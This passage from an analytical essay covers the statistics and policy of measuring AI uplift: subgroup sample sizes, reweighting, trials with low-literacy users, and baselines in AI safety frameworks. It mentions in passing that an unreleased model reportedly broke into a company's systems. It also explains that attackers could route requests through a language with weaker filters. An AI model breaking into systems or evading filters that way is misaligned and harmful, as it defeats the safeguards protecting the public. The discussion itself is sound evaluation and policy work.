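standard error of the difference in uplift = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in uplift between two populations is twice that of the average uplift, and halving a standard error takes four times as many participants. Detecting a difference as large as the average uplift therefore takes four times as many participants as detecting the average itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. In general, the multiplier is (2/r)², where r is the difference divided by the average.

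In the grant example, the graduates gain 10 points and the people with little schooling gain 30, so the average gain and the difference between the groups are both 20 points. By a conventional calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the average gain would require about 160 people, and the same chance of detecting the difference would require about 640. If the gains were 15 and 25 points instead, the average would still be 20, but detecting the difference would require about 2,500 people.

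*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) found the same pattern in simulated trials. Detecting a difference between subgroups took four times the sample when the difference was as large as the overall effect, and at least 100 times when it was less than a fifth of that effect. The AI trial guidelines advise planning for about four times the sample, which is too small if the difference is smaller than the overall effect. They also recommend a stricter significance threshold for new claims (p < 0.005 instead of 0.05), which multiplies the required sample by about 1.7 and would raise the 640 people to about 1,100.

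A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 29% chance of detecting an equally large difference between groups, according to *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes and colleagues, 2004). For a difference half as large, Gelman puts the chance at 10%. In that case, the estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true difference. When a small trial finds a striking gap between two groups, the true gap is probably smaller.

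Researchers sometimes test each group separately. If they find a significant gain among graduates but not among people with little schooling, they may conclude that AI helps only graduates. But one group can miss significance by chance even if both gain equally. When Brookes and colleagues simulated trials with no real difference in effect between groups, separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on the size of the overall effect and of the trial. A direct test of the difference was wrong in 5% of cases, the intended error rate.

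Many decisions don't require a comparison between populations. An agency that serves only people with little schooling needs to know their uplift, not whether it is larger than graduates' uplift. About 80 people from that group would be enough to detect a 30-point gain, far fewer than it would take to test both groups and show that their uplift differs.

### Reweighting the results

If a trial has measured uplift in each group, researchers can estimate the average for another population by *reweighting*, which means counting each group according to its share of that population:

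average uplift in the target population = sum over groups of (group's share × group's uplift)

Suppose a district's adults are 20% graduates, 40% people with little schooling, 25% people new to the internet and 15% local-language users.

| Group | Share | Gain from offering | Share × gain | Gain from use | Share × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: graduates | 20% | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| B: little schooling | 40% | 30 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
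| C: new to the internet | 25% | 12 | 3 | 30 | 7.5 |
| D: local-language users | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Whole district | 100% | | 18.5 | | 23 |

Offering the assistant to everyone would raise success by 18.5 points, and the gain would be 23 points if everyone used it. A trial of graduates alone would have shown a gain of 10 points.

The 23-point figure is based on the assumption that the people in group C who ignored the assistant would gain as much from using it as those who used it. They might gain less, since they may have had good reasons to ignore it. The average gain among people who use the assistant is lower, about 21.8 points, because fewer of them come from group C.

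Researchers should reweight success rates or point gains, not ratios. With full use, success in the district rises from 30.25% to 53.25%, a ratio of 1.76. Averaging the four groups' ratios with the same weights gives 3.0, mostly because success in group C rises sevenfold.

Reweighting a badly unbalanced sample also makes the results less precise. If a trial has 340 graduates and 20 people from each other group, the 20 people with little schooling represent 40% of the district. The reweighted average is then about as precise as one from 81 people recruited in proportion to the district's population, if results vary equally within every group. With 100 people in each group, it would be about as precise as one from 351 people recruited that way. Equal groups therefore lose little precision here, and they make it easier to compare groups.

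With many traits, there may be too few people in each combination to calculate a separate uplift. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes alternatives. One is to use the trial data to build a statistical model that predicts results from people's traits, then apply it to the target population. Another is to estimate *p*, the chance that somebody with given traits is in the trial rather than the target sample, and count each participant (1 − p)/p times. A participant with p = 0.8 then counts as a quarter of a person, and one with p = 0.1 counts as nine people. A third combines both methods.

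For the target population, these methods need only data on people's traits, which might come from a household survey, so nobody outside the trial has to try the AI.

### What has to be true

Dahabreh and colleagues list the conditions under which this works. In terms of an uplift study, they are:

- the AI and the control condition are the same in both places, and being in a study doesn't itself change how people perform;
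- the researchers assigned the AI at random, and everyone had some chance of being in either group;
- people with the same measured traits would have the same average results inside and outside the trial;
- every relevant kind of person had some chance of taking part.

A well-run trial of a clearly defined treatment should meet the conditions about treatment and random assignment, unless the company has since replaced the model. Dahabreh and colleagues call the condition about equal average results "strong and untestable". If only the average gain matters, researchers can relax this condition slightly and require people with the same traits to have the same gain, but not the same success rates.

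Volunteers for an AI trial may be more curious than other people with the same schooling and reading ability. Researchers can't rule this out, but they can calculate how much it would change the result. If people with little schooling outside the trial gained 20 points instead of 30, the average gain from offering the AI would fall from 18.5 to 14.5 points. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) develops formal versions of this check, and notes that judging whether volunteers are comparable to similar people outside the trial takes knowledge of the subject matter.

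*The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results* (Stuart, Cole and colleagues, 2010) proposes another check, which is to reweight the control group's results to match the population and compare them with outcomes in the population without the treatment. In the grant example, the control results predict that about 30% of the district's adults succeed without the assistant. If official records show 15%, the trial may have attracted unusually capable people, or its control condition may have given them more help than usual. A match supports the estimate of Y0 but does not show that people outside the trial would do equally well with AI.

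### Weighting on the wrong trait

Reweighting can mislead if it uses the wrong trait. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but researchers recorded only language proficiency, which tends to rise with age.

If proficiency is higher in New York because New Yorkers are older, the researchers should reweight. If New Yorkers are the same age but learned the language earlier, reweighting would introduce an error. The data on proficiency and outcomes fit both explanations, so researchers have to know why the two cities differ.

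Weighting by schooling causes the same problem when uplift depends on reading skill. In the earlier example of an assistant with written answers, it would give an estimated gain of 17.5 points for a district where the true gain is 10. Measuring reading skill in both places would fix this if reading skill explains the difference.

### When a group is missing

Weighting cannot recover the results of a group that nobody tested. The weighted sum has no measured uplift to multiply by that group's share, and in the formula (1 − p)/p, p is zero, so the weight is undefined.

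If the trial left out people new to the internet, researchers could drop them from the average and rescale the other shares, which gives a gain of 15.5/0.75, or about 20.7 points, from offering AI. This assumes that the missing people also gain 20.7 points, but their true gain is 12. If the researchers knew only that 5% of the missing group succeed without AI, the group's gain could be anything from −5 to 95 points, and the district's average would lie between about 14 and 39 points. Narrowing that range requires data from the group or an assumption about it.

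A trial's results can still apply to people it excluded if the trait that kept them out doesn't affect the result. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a trial limited to certain locations, where location makes no difference once researchers account for other traits. The results of a chatbot trial in one city may therefore apply to a similar city. But if everyone in the trial had to read the instructions, researchers can't use weighting to apply the results to people who can't read.

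### Including people who do not read

Before a trial starts, ordinary quality controls can exclude people who can't read. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends language checks, equipment checks and electronic consent forms. These are reasonable in an online study of office workers. In a study that includes people who can't read, researchers should ask participants to describe the study in their own words, then record their spoken agreement instead of collecting a signature. Participants should be able to show their results by speaking or acting, for instance by telling a clerk what to put on a form. Scorers can work from transcripts that don't reveal who had the AI.

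A survey in rural India shows how the method of asking may affect who answers. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of putting the same ten questions to 315 married women in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, all of whom gave spoken consent. The questions moved from age and schooling to menstruation and contraception. On average, the women answered 46% of the questions in a paper interview, 51% on a web form, 68% and 74% with two simpler voice systems, and 83% and 89% with two conversational AI systems designed to sound respectful and familiar. Only 86 of the 315 women answered the last question.

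The study was not randomized. Each of 21 volunteers used one method with 15 women, so differences between volunteers or villages could explain part of the result. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers using the same method, but each method had only three or four volunteers, so this check could easily have missed them. It's also unclear how much of the gap came from reading, because in the paper interviews a volunteer read every question aloud and wrote down the answer. The women may have preferred not to discuss contraception with a local person.

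Maurya did not check whether the answers were true, and more answers are not necessarily better data. The study selected women by schooling instead of testing their reading. It had no formal ethics board approval and did not tell the women they were talking to an AI. An uplift study should tell participants this, since their willingness to use and trust an AI is part of what the study measures.

Helpers are another difficulty. Someone who dials the number, rewords a question or explains an answer may supply the very skill that the participant lacks. Suppose a trial measures how many people who can't read manage to book a clinic visit (invented numbers):

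| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| With a helper | 40% | 60% | 20 |

People who have both the AI and a helper score 50 points higher than people who have neither, but the helper alone would produce 30 of those points. Providing the AI without helpers should produce a gain of 5 points. Researchers should therefore give both groups the same kind of help and match it to what people will have outside the trial. Each helper should work with both groups, so that one very good helper doesn't make the AI look better. Recordings would show whether helpers went beyond their instructions.

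### Simulated users

Finding and testing these groups is slow, so researchers may be tempted to use simulated users instead. They can prompt a language model to write what a farmer with little schooling might ask, pass the messages to a chatbot and score the outcome. This costs little and can produce thousands of conversations.

Bean and colleagues tested medical chatbots with both members of the UK public and simulated patients. The simulated conversations did not predict the failures they saw with real people. One likely reason is that a model playing a patient, given the whole scenario, tends to pass on the details and follow the advice, which the real participants often failed to do.

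The groups missing from trials are probably the hardest to simulate. People who have never been online have written little of the text that models learn from. A simulated user can make spelling mistakes yet read the reply easily, and it doesn't have to stop when phone credit runs out. Running 10,000 simulated users instead of 100 would narrow the confidence interval but not correct these errors. In the reweighting formula, simulation fills in the missing group's uplift with an assumed value, which only data from real members of the group can test.

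Simulated messages are more useful for testing the assistant. Before a trial, a team could vary the fluency of simulated requests, as Zhou and colleagues did, to find questions the assistant misunderstands. The team could then measure uplift with people.

### What to report

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It covers only tests in which a model answers questions, but McCaslin and colleagues add provisional advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with researchers who have run them. The list below combines that advice with the 2026 guidelines for AI trials. The items on reading, helpers and weights are additions for studies of several populations.

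- **Participants:** how the study defined labels such as "novice", how it recruited people, and their age, schooling, reading level, working language, earlier internet access and experience with the task and with AI.
- **Exclusions:** how many people the researchers screened and turned away, and why, including anyone who failed a language or equipment check.
- **Fit with the target population:** how the participants differ from the people whom the decision concerns, both overall and within the AI and control groups.
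- **AI access:** the exact models, their safeguards and tools, and any training. Giving the same training to both groups prevents it from adding to the measured uplift.
- **Control condition:** what people without the AI could use, how researchers monitored this, and any cases of forbidden use.
- **Helpers:** what they did for each group, and whether users will have similar help outside the study.
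- **Results for each group:** the number of people, Y0, Y1, their difference with a confidence interval, take-up, and the effects of offering and of use.
- **Harms for each group:** all of them, including those too rare to be statistically significant, because an average gain can hide a loss in one group.
- **Comparisons between groups:** which ones the researchers planned before collecting data, and how large a difference the study could detect.
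- **Weights:** the source and date of the population shares, the assumptions behind them, and the result if those assumptions are wrong.
- **Limits:** the groups that nobody tested and the settings to which the result should not be applied.

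## Choosing the baseline for a policy decision

A company deciding whether to release a model and an aid agency deciding whether to pay for it need different comparisons, even when they use the same trial. The company needs to know how much more harm people could do once the model is available, while the agency needs to know whether the same money would help more people if spent elsewhere.

### The users and alternatives that policies name

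Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and list the precautions each threshold triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about its baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. The concern in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* is "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale".

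The table compares these with Amazon's test, Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with EU law. The table covers the wording of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, not the tests behind them.

| Policy | User | Alternative |
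|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known weapons | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | The tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None named |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Hiring a world-leading specialist, with AI no better than the best of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | None named |
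| Meta, known weapons | Actors with low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources |
| Amazon | People with minimal technical training | Web search, published research and forums |
| SB 53 | None named; the act refers to "expert-level assistance" | Public information from sources other than large AI models |
| EU code | "Malicious actors" | None named |

The users Anthropic and Amazon describe overlap less than the similar wording suggests. Anthropic gives someone with an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, while Amazon's entry rules would exclude a biology graduate from its biology group. A model that helped only biology graduates could cross Anthropic's threshold and still pass Amazon's test.

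Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people make known weapons. It doesn't specify a baseline for comparison, so whoever runs the test has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses more than one baseline. Tier 2 repeats the wording about novices and 2021. Tier 1 covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". Search engines now include AI-written answers, so a new model could offer little advantage over today's search engines but a large advantage over the tools of 2021. It would then fit the definitions of both tiers.

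In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI did so because it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its highest threshold for hacking, and because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither reason concerns novices or the tools of 2021. OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra in September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December.

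### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to the risk from tools people already have. The case for using it is that decision-makers should count only what their decision changes. If a library book explains a procedure as well as a chatbot does, withholding the chatbot's explanation protects nobody and inconveniences students and doctors who had good reasons to ask.

"Tools people already have" could include other AI models, but SB 53 rules them out. The act exempts information that people can already get in a similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model), so a company can't defend its chatbot by pointing to a rival's. The exemption also covers only information. A textbook may describe a laboratory procedure, but it can't look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. It is less clear whether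 the exemption covers a chatbot's answer that someone has posted on a public forum, since the forum is arguably a different source.

If the baseline includes rival models, the marginal risk of every company's model can be zero at the same time. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and either model alone raises the success rate at a dangerous task from 10% to 50%. If one company withdraws its model, people switch to the other and the success rate stays at 50%. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk, even though having the models available raises the success rate by 40 percentage points.

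The baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. A regulator that can restrict both models should compare them with the 10% success rate without either model. A company that controls only one should consider how its rival would respond. If there were a one-in-four chance that the rival would withdraw its model too, the company's withdrawal would reduce success by 10 percentage points on average.

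Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That could happen, but any company can use the same argument to justify continuing, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

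OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and admit publicly that it is doing so. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would stop two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards as a careless rival weakened its own, provided OpenAI's stayed slightly stronger. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more generally to excusing a company's failings because other companies share them.

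### A fixed past baseline

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, doesn't rise when rival developers release better models, so those releases can't make a new model's uplift look smaller. It also captures the cumulative uplift from a series of models, which can be large even if each model adds only a little over the one before.

With a fixed baseline, each new model's measured uplift includes gains that earlier models already provided, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it is worse than those already on sale. This matters if a government wants to know which model to restrict first, but not if crossing the threshold simply means that a model needs safeguards, since every model above the threshold should have them.

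The choice of baseline date also needs a reason. OpenAI uses 2021 for biology but 2024 for AI research, where a model reaches the High threshold if it is as useful as giving every researcher a skilled engineering assistant. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline that includes AI as good as the best models of 2023. Any help GPT-4 could give counts as uplift over a 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT, but not over a 2023 baseline, which includes GPT-4.

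Defences change too. If companies that make DNA to order now screen their customers more strictly than in 2021, a would-be attacker may be no closer to success despite having much better advice. To isolate the effect of the tools, researchers can make both groups face today's obstacles and limit the comparison group to the tools of 2021.

### Absolute capability

Another approach is to measure what people can do with the model, or what the model can do alone, without subtracting a baseline. This takes less work because it needs no control group, and nobody can change the result by choosing a convenient baseline.

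Measuring absolute capability credits the model with results people could have achieved without it. Amazon's model produced some expert-level instructions in all four weapons domains but gave people a material advantage over web search in only one. A company that acted on absolute capability alone would have restricted help in all four.

The weakness disappears when almost nobody could do the task before. Uplift is Y1 − Y0, so if Y0 is close to zero, uplift is almost the same as Y1. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" thresholds for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent", and most of them include no comparison with older tools. For hacking, the threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra meets this threshold. OpenAI didn't need a trial with novices to decide this, because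 the capability doesn't depend on who is using the model.

For known weapons, the comparison can't be left out so easily, because some people can already make them.

### Present situation or best alternative

For beneficial uses, an obvious baseline is how people manage now. Researchers can observe this directly, and comparing against it shows the change people would experience. But people who now have almost nothing will gain from nearly any programme, so this baseline makes most proposals look good. Using it can also mean treating an injustice as unchangeable. If a village has no clinic because the government never paid for one, comparing a chatbot with "no clinic" leaves out the option of building one.

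The baseline can also change over time without AI. If 5% of people can claim a grant now, but cheaper phones would raise that to 15% within two years, an AI service that raises the share to 35% adds 30 percentage points at first and 20 after two years.

Doctors argued over this kind of baseline in the 1990s. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France found that the drug zidovudine cut the rate of mother-to-child HIV transmission from 25.5% to 8.3%. The full course cost about $800 per mother, far more than health services in poor countries could afford, so researchers began testing shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, mostly against a placebo.

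Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe criticized these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They found that 15 of 16 trials in developing countries gave some women no antiretroviral drug, although doctors knew of one that worked. Lurie and Wolfe wanted researchers to compare the short course with the full one. They argued that poverty did not justify letting babies catch a preventable infection, and that the low local standard of care resulted from drug prices, not medical judgement.

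Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the main US agencies for medical research and disease control, defended the placebo. They argued that health ministries needed to know whether a short course they could afford was better than no treatment, which was what women were getting. If a trial found the short course worse than the full one, ministries would still not know whether it was worth buying.

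Two trials in Thailand show what each comparison can reveal. One compared a short course with a placebo, and transmission was 9.4% with the course and 18.9% with the placebo. The other compared courses of different lengths, and the researchers stopped giving the shortest one after an early check found transmission of 10.5% with it and 4.1% with the longest. A ministry would want to know both that the short course was much better than nothing and that it was much worse than the best treatment.

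The dispute was partly about what researchers owe participants, and the comparison that meets this duty isn't always the one a policymaker needs. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki now generally requires a comparison with the best proven treatment. It allows exceptions for compelling scientific reasons, but not where participants would risk serious or irreversible harm. Leaving a control group without a chatbot for an electricity-bill task is unlikely to hurt anyone. In a trial of medical advice, however, researchers may have to give the control group proven help that people outside the trial lack. They can then use clinic records to estimate how people manage now, although this comparison is weaker because it isn't randomized.

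### A decision with a rival programme

Suppose an agency wants to help people new to the internet claim a grant, as in the earlier example of group C. Currently, 5% succeed. The agency could subsidize mobile data and teach people to search, which would raise success to 25%, or it could provide an AI assistant, which would raise success to 35%. Suppose for now that everyone offered either programme uses it.

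The success rate with the assistant is 30 points above the present rate but only 10 points above the rate the search programme would achieve. The agency can't choose between the programmes from these numbers alone, because the programmes may cost different amounts. Suppose the search programme costs $20 per person and the agency values each extra successful claim at $200 (all of these numbers are invented).

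| Cost of AI per person | Cost per extra success, compared with the present | Cost per extra success, compared with the search programme |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $50 | AI is both cheaper and better |
| $25 | $83 | $50 |
| $50 | $167 | $300 |

The search programme has a net benefit of $20 per person (0.20 × $200 − $20), compared with only $10 for the assistant (0.30 × $200 − $50). It produces two-thirds as many extra successes as the assistant for $20 per person instead of $50, so the assistant's additional successes cost $300 each, more than the $200 they are worth. A report that compared AI only with the present would put the assistant's cost at $167 per extra success, which would make it look worth buying and lead the agency to approve the worse programme.

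If the agency has enough money to cover everyone, the assistant is the better choice as long as it costs less than $40 per person. If the budget would run out first, the agency should choose the programme with the lower cost per extra success compared with the present situation, and the limit falls to $30. With $10,000, for example, the agency could put 500 people through the search programme and get 100 extra successes, or give a $35 assistant to about 286 people and get about 86.

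Take-up can also reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, only 40% of group C used the assistant, so offering it would raise success by 12 points, to 17%. The search programme achieves more than that if everyone takes part. The assistant adds more than the search programme only if its take-up is more than two-thirds as high.

The best affordable alternative is therefore the most useful baseline for a purchase, but someone has to think of it. A supplier may compare its product with a weak rival, and an agency may never consider paying a clerk to visit once a month. The buyer may also be unable to choose that alternative. If the agency's budget rules allow it to buy software but not mobile data, it can't choose the search programme, though the government that wrote the rules might be able to.

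### Current practice or no programme

Health economists disagree about whether to measure a programme against current practice or against no intervention. Most cost-effectiveness studies use current practice, because a health ministry usually wants to know what one change would add.

WHO-CHOICE, a World Health Organization project for comparing health programmes, instead estimates what would happen if a country had no programmes against a disease, then compares both existing and proposed programmes with that. Christopher Murray and colleagues gave two main reasons for this in 2000. Current practice varies so much between countries that a result from one is hard to use in another, and a study that starts from current practice doesn't show whether the current programmes are worth their cost.

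Suppose the grant agency already spends $10 per person on printed leaflets, and the leaflets account for 2 of the 5 points of success in group C, so each success due to leaflets costs $500. Comparing every option with no programme reveals this cost. It also shows that, for every 1,000 people, moving $10,000 from leaflets to the search programme would produce about 100 successes instead of 20. Comparing AI with the present would not reveal this, because the agency pays for the leaflets either way.

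Nobody has observed a country with no programmes, so analysts have to estimate that baseline by subtracting the effects of existing ones, and errors in those estimates carry over into every comparison. Governments also can't start afresh, since closing a service takes time and may cost money. A hypothetical baseline therefore suits a review of the whole budget, while current practice suits a decision about one addition to it.

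### Average users and worst-case users

An aid agency can usually add up gains across people, because one more successful claim is worth about the same whoever makes it. It should still check each group for losses, because the average may not show them. The AI business adviser in Kenya had no detectable effect on average but harmed the weaker businesses.

For a dangerous capability, a small group may account for nearly all of the added harm. Suppose 1,000 people would try to carry out an attack (the numbers are invented again):

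| Group | People who would try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 950 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Some training | 45 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| Experts | 5 | 20% | 21% | 0.05 |

The average uplift is only about 0.1 percentage points, but the 45 people with some training gain 2 points each and account for about 86% of the extra attacks. A safeguard aimed at the kind of help they need would do far more good than one aimed at beginners.

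Multiplying the average uplift by 1,000 people gives the correct total of about one extra attack. But nobody has a list of would-be attackers, so nobody can calculate the average with the right weights. If 450 of the 1,000 had some training instead of 45, the total would be about nine. Reporting the uplift of the group that gains most makes a release decision less dependent on a guess about how many would-be attackers have training.

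Picking out the group with the highest measured uplift tends to overstate that group's uplift, because chance raises some estimates. If ten groups all had the same true uplift and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 8 points too high on average. A company should therefore name the groups it worries about before the trial and recruit enough people from each. It also has to judge whether each group is realistic. A retired weapons scientist with unlimited money might gain the most from a model, but if no such person wants to attack anyone, that gain adds no risk.

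### Open weights

When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download and run the model. The company can't recall those copies, although it can withdraw a model that it hosts or add safeguards to it later. A baseline for open weights therefore has to cover the years after the release.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing open models by asking what risk and what defences would exist without them, what evidence there is that an open model adds to the risk, and how easily society could defend against the added risk. They concluded that the research available at the time was not good enough to answer these questions for most kinds of misuse.

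Both sides of the comparison change over time. If another developer would have released an equally capable open model nine months later, the first release is responsible for about nine months of added risk, not for everything people do with the model afterwards. This argument is fair if the other release is certain, but weaker if other developers are waiting for someone to go first, because each could then use the others' plans as an excuse to release.

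People with the weights can also remove safeguards and train the model further, so its abilities on the day of release may understate what it will eventually let people do. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats any single test as a lower bound, and it lists *fine-tuning* (further training on selected examples) as a suitable step when a company plans to release weights. A trial would underestimate Y1 if it tested only the original model, and might underestimate the future Y0 if it compared the model only with today's tools.

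Open models can greatly benefit the groups that most trials leave out. A health worker without an internet connection can use a small open model stored on a phone, and a university can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Someone judging those benefits should compare the open model with what these groups use now, even if the risk assessment uses a different baseline.

### Safeguards in each language

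A company deciding how much to spend on safeguards in another language needs to compare its model under the present safeguards with the same model under better ones. It doesn't need a comparison with web search for this decision.

Suppose the safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests in English but 70% in a language that accounts for 1% of use. An English speaker with a translation tool could write requests in that language, and the share that gets through would rise from 5% to 30%. The average block rate across all requests is 94.75%, which barely reflects this weakness because so few requests are in that language. For people who can switch languages, the level of protection depends on the language with the weakest safeguards. The gain from switching would be smaller if the model also gave worse answers in that language.

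The simplest remedy is a stricter filter, but it will also block more harmless requests. Suppose it blocks an additional 80 out of every 1,000 harmless health questions, and that 80% of English speakers can find an answer elsewhere but only 20% of local-language users can. The stricter filter then leaves 16 of those questions unanswered for English speakers and 64 for local-language users, four times as many. This is a reason to pay for a filter that works well in the local language instead of making a poor one stricter.

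The company should use two baselines for this decision because it affects two groups of people. For would-be attackers, the baseline is what they could get through other languages or other tools. For ordinary users, it is what they would do if the chatbot turned them away.

### Picking a baseline to suit a conclusion

If several baselines are reasonable, people can choose the one that favours them. In the grant example, a company selling the assistant could advertise a gain of 30 points, while a company selling mobile data could reply that AI adds only 10, and both would be right. An AI developer might even compare its model with no AI when advertising it, and with last year's model in its safety report.

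The usual answer is to fix the baseline before collecting data. Gupta and colleagues write that studies of weapons uplift are hard to compare partly because their baselines differ, and they recommend setting explicit baselines and criteria in advance. This stops researchers from trying several comparisons and publishing the most convenient one. But a developer could still choose a convenient baseline at the start, because developers often have a good idea of what result each comparison will produce. Someone else should therefore choose the baseline, such as a regulator for a release decision. For a public service, the people who will use it could also help choose.

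Companies can also change their policies after setting them. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that one version revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That may well be an improvement, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show what changed. But a reader can't easily tell whether a revised threshold is better or just more convenient for the company. A company that revises a threshold could report its next result under both the old and new wording to show whether the revision changed the decision.

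Reporting several baselines also helps, because readers can then make whichever comparison matters to them. But each extra condition needs more participants, and a long list of comparisons gives advocates more numbers to choose from.

A policy should name one baseline as the basis for the decision and treat the others as context. The best baseline is usually what would happen if the decision-maker chose the other option. For an agency choosing between two programmes, that means the outcome under the other programme. For a regulator that can restrict every model, it is a world in which no model is available without safeguards. People may still disagree about what would happen under the other option, but evidence can show whose forecast is closer.
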